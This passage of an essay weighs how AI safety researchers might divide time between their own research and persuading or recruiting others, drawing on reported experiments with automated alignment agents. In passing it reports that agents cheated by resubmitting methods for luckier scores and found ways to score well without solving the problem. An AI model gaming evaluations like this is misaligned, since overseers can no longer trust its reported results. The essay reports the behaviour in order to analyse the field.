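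The QARY model discounts future research by 20% a year. The modellers argue that early work in a young subfield matters more, because the first three researchers can set its direction in a way the three-hundredth can't. At that rate, a permanent change of topic is worth about four and a half years of research done today. If research stops mattering after three years, the change is worth about 2.2 years. The student programmes would lose far more of their value, since most of their participants' research comes years after graduation.

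AI safety's growth suggests a steeper discount on future research. If one person's contribution shrinks in proportion to the size of the field, then growth of 50% a year, the rate from 2017 to 2025, makes research a third less valuable each year. Dario Amodei holds a version of the opposite view, that safety research gets more valuable as the systems being studied become more like the dangerous ones. If that is right, the work recruits will do in two years deserves more weight, provided that is soon enough to matter.

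### When an hour of research costs four dollars

The value of human research time also depends on what AI systems can do on their own. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the company's model Claude worked on getting a strong AI to learn well from a weaker AI supervisor. People may one day face the same problem when supervising AI more capable than they are. On a scale where 0 is the weak supervisor's performance and 1 is the best the strong AI could achieve, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies reached 0.97 after five more days, at about $22 per copy per hour. But their best method brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models.

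*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an attempt to fix ten known faults of AI models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model, trained the model for about half an hour, looked at the score and tried again. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the small model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

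For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, against the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. If all five agents worked throughout, overtaking the humans cost about $130 in model use, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. (The $4 leaves out the computing needed for training.)

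The contest favoured the agents, because the researchers could not improve their ideas after submitting them, while the agents kept the best of about 150 scored attempts and so benefited from lucky results. Chen and colleagues don't regard it as a direct comparison and note that researchers at the frontier developers might have done better. They caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score.

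Another part of the experiment is more relevant to the value of human researchers' time. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both groups did about equally well. In the spring, agents with different starting points had made much more progress than agents without them, so human guidance may already have lost some of its value, although the tasks were different. The test was narrow because the guidance was a single written idea that agents could drop after giving it a fair try.

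The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in such results, but it has published the code so that others can check them.

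#### What is left for people

A researcher who only invents training methods for faults that already have good tests now competes with an AI agent that costs about a fortieth as much. If the agents are as good as they look, that researcher's time has lost most of its value, and so has the time of anyone they might recruit to do the same work.

The agents can't improve without a score, though. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no tests because they are new or rare, and others may appear only in tasks lasting days, which make each experiment slow and expensive. They propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Anthropic expected in the spring that checking results would replace having ideas as the main bottleneck. Its agents had already found ways to score well without solving the problem, so people had to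 inspect the methods to be sure they worked.

Deciding what to measure and noticing when a good score is false both take experience. This lowers the multiplier for recruiting students for two reasons. Automation cuts the useful hours they have left, and their judgement compares worse with a senior researcher's than their coding does. The multiplier for experienced engineers changes much less. Students who learn to build tests would be better recruits than students who learn to run the experiments that agents now run.

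Because agents are now cheap, a researcher can also try to persuade developers to spend more on automated safety research. An extra $1 million buys about 250,000 agent-hours at $4 each, as many hours as 125 people work in a year. At the spring's rate of $22, which included training costs, it buys about 45,000 hours, or the yearly hours of 23 people. These hours are useful only for problems with good tests, and somebody has to check the output. Even so, one successful conversation with the person who controls a computing budget could now add more hours than years of recruiting.

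Automation may also reduce the need for persuasion in some cases. The fix that Claude Sonnet 5 found used only about 2,400 training examples, so a developer would give up little by adopting something like it. Under the adoption rule, when developers have to give up less for safety, those who care only moderately about risk will adopt it too. Persuasion will matter most for faults that nobody can yet measure, because researchers have no easy fix to offer and no score to prove that one is needed.

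### Questions to answer before dividing the time

A researcher can't calculate the right split, but rough answers to a few questions will rule out many bad ones.

- Who exactly would the persuasion reach, and what would they do differently within the next six months? If the answer is only that they would be more worried, the gain is probably close to zero.
- What would those people do anyway? A student who has already applied to three safety fellowships needs a reference more than an argument.
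- How many useful hours would they have after training, on the researcher's own timeline, and could an agent do that work by then?
- What would the researcher produce in the same hours? Somebody close to finishing an experiment that would convince sceptics should usually finish it first.
- Could someone else do the persuading as well? If so, the researcher should keep to the part that needs technical knowledge or an existing friendship.
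- What could go wrong, and would the researcher hear about it? People put off by a bad argument rarely write to explain.
- How will the researcher check whether it worked? Writing down a guess at *p* beforehand and contacting everyone a year later takes an hour or two, and after several rounds it gives the researcher a better estimate than anybody has now.
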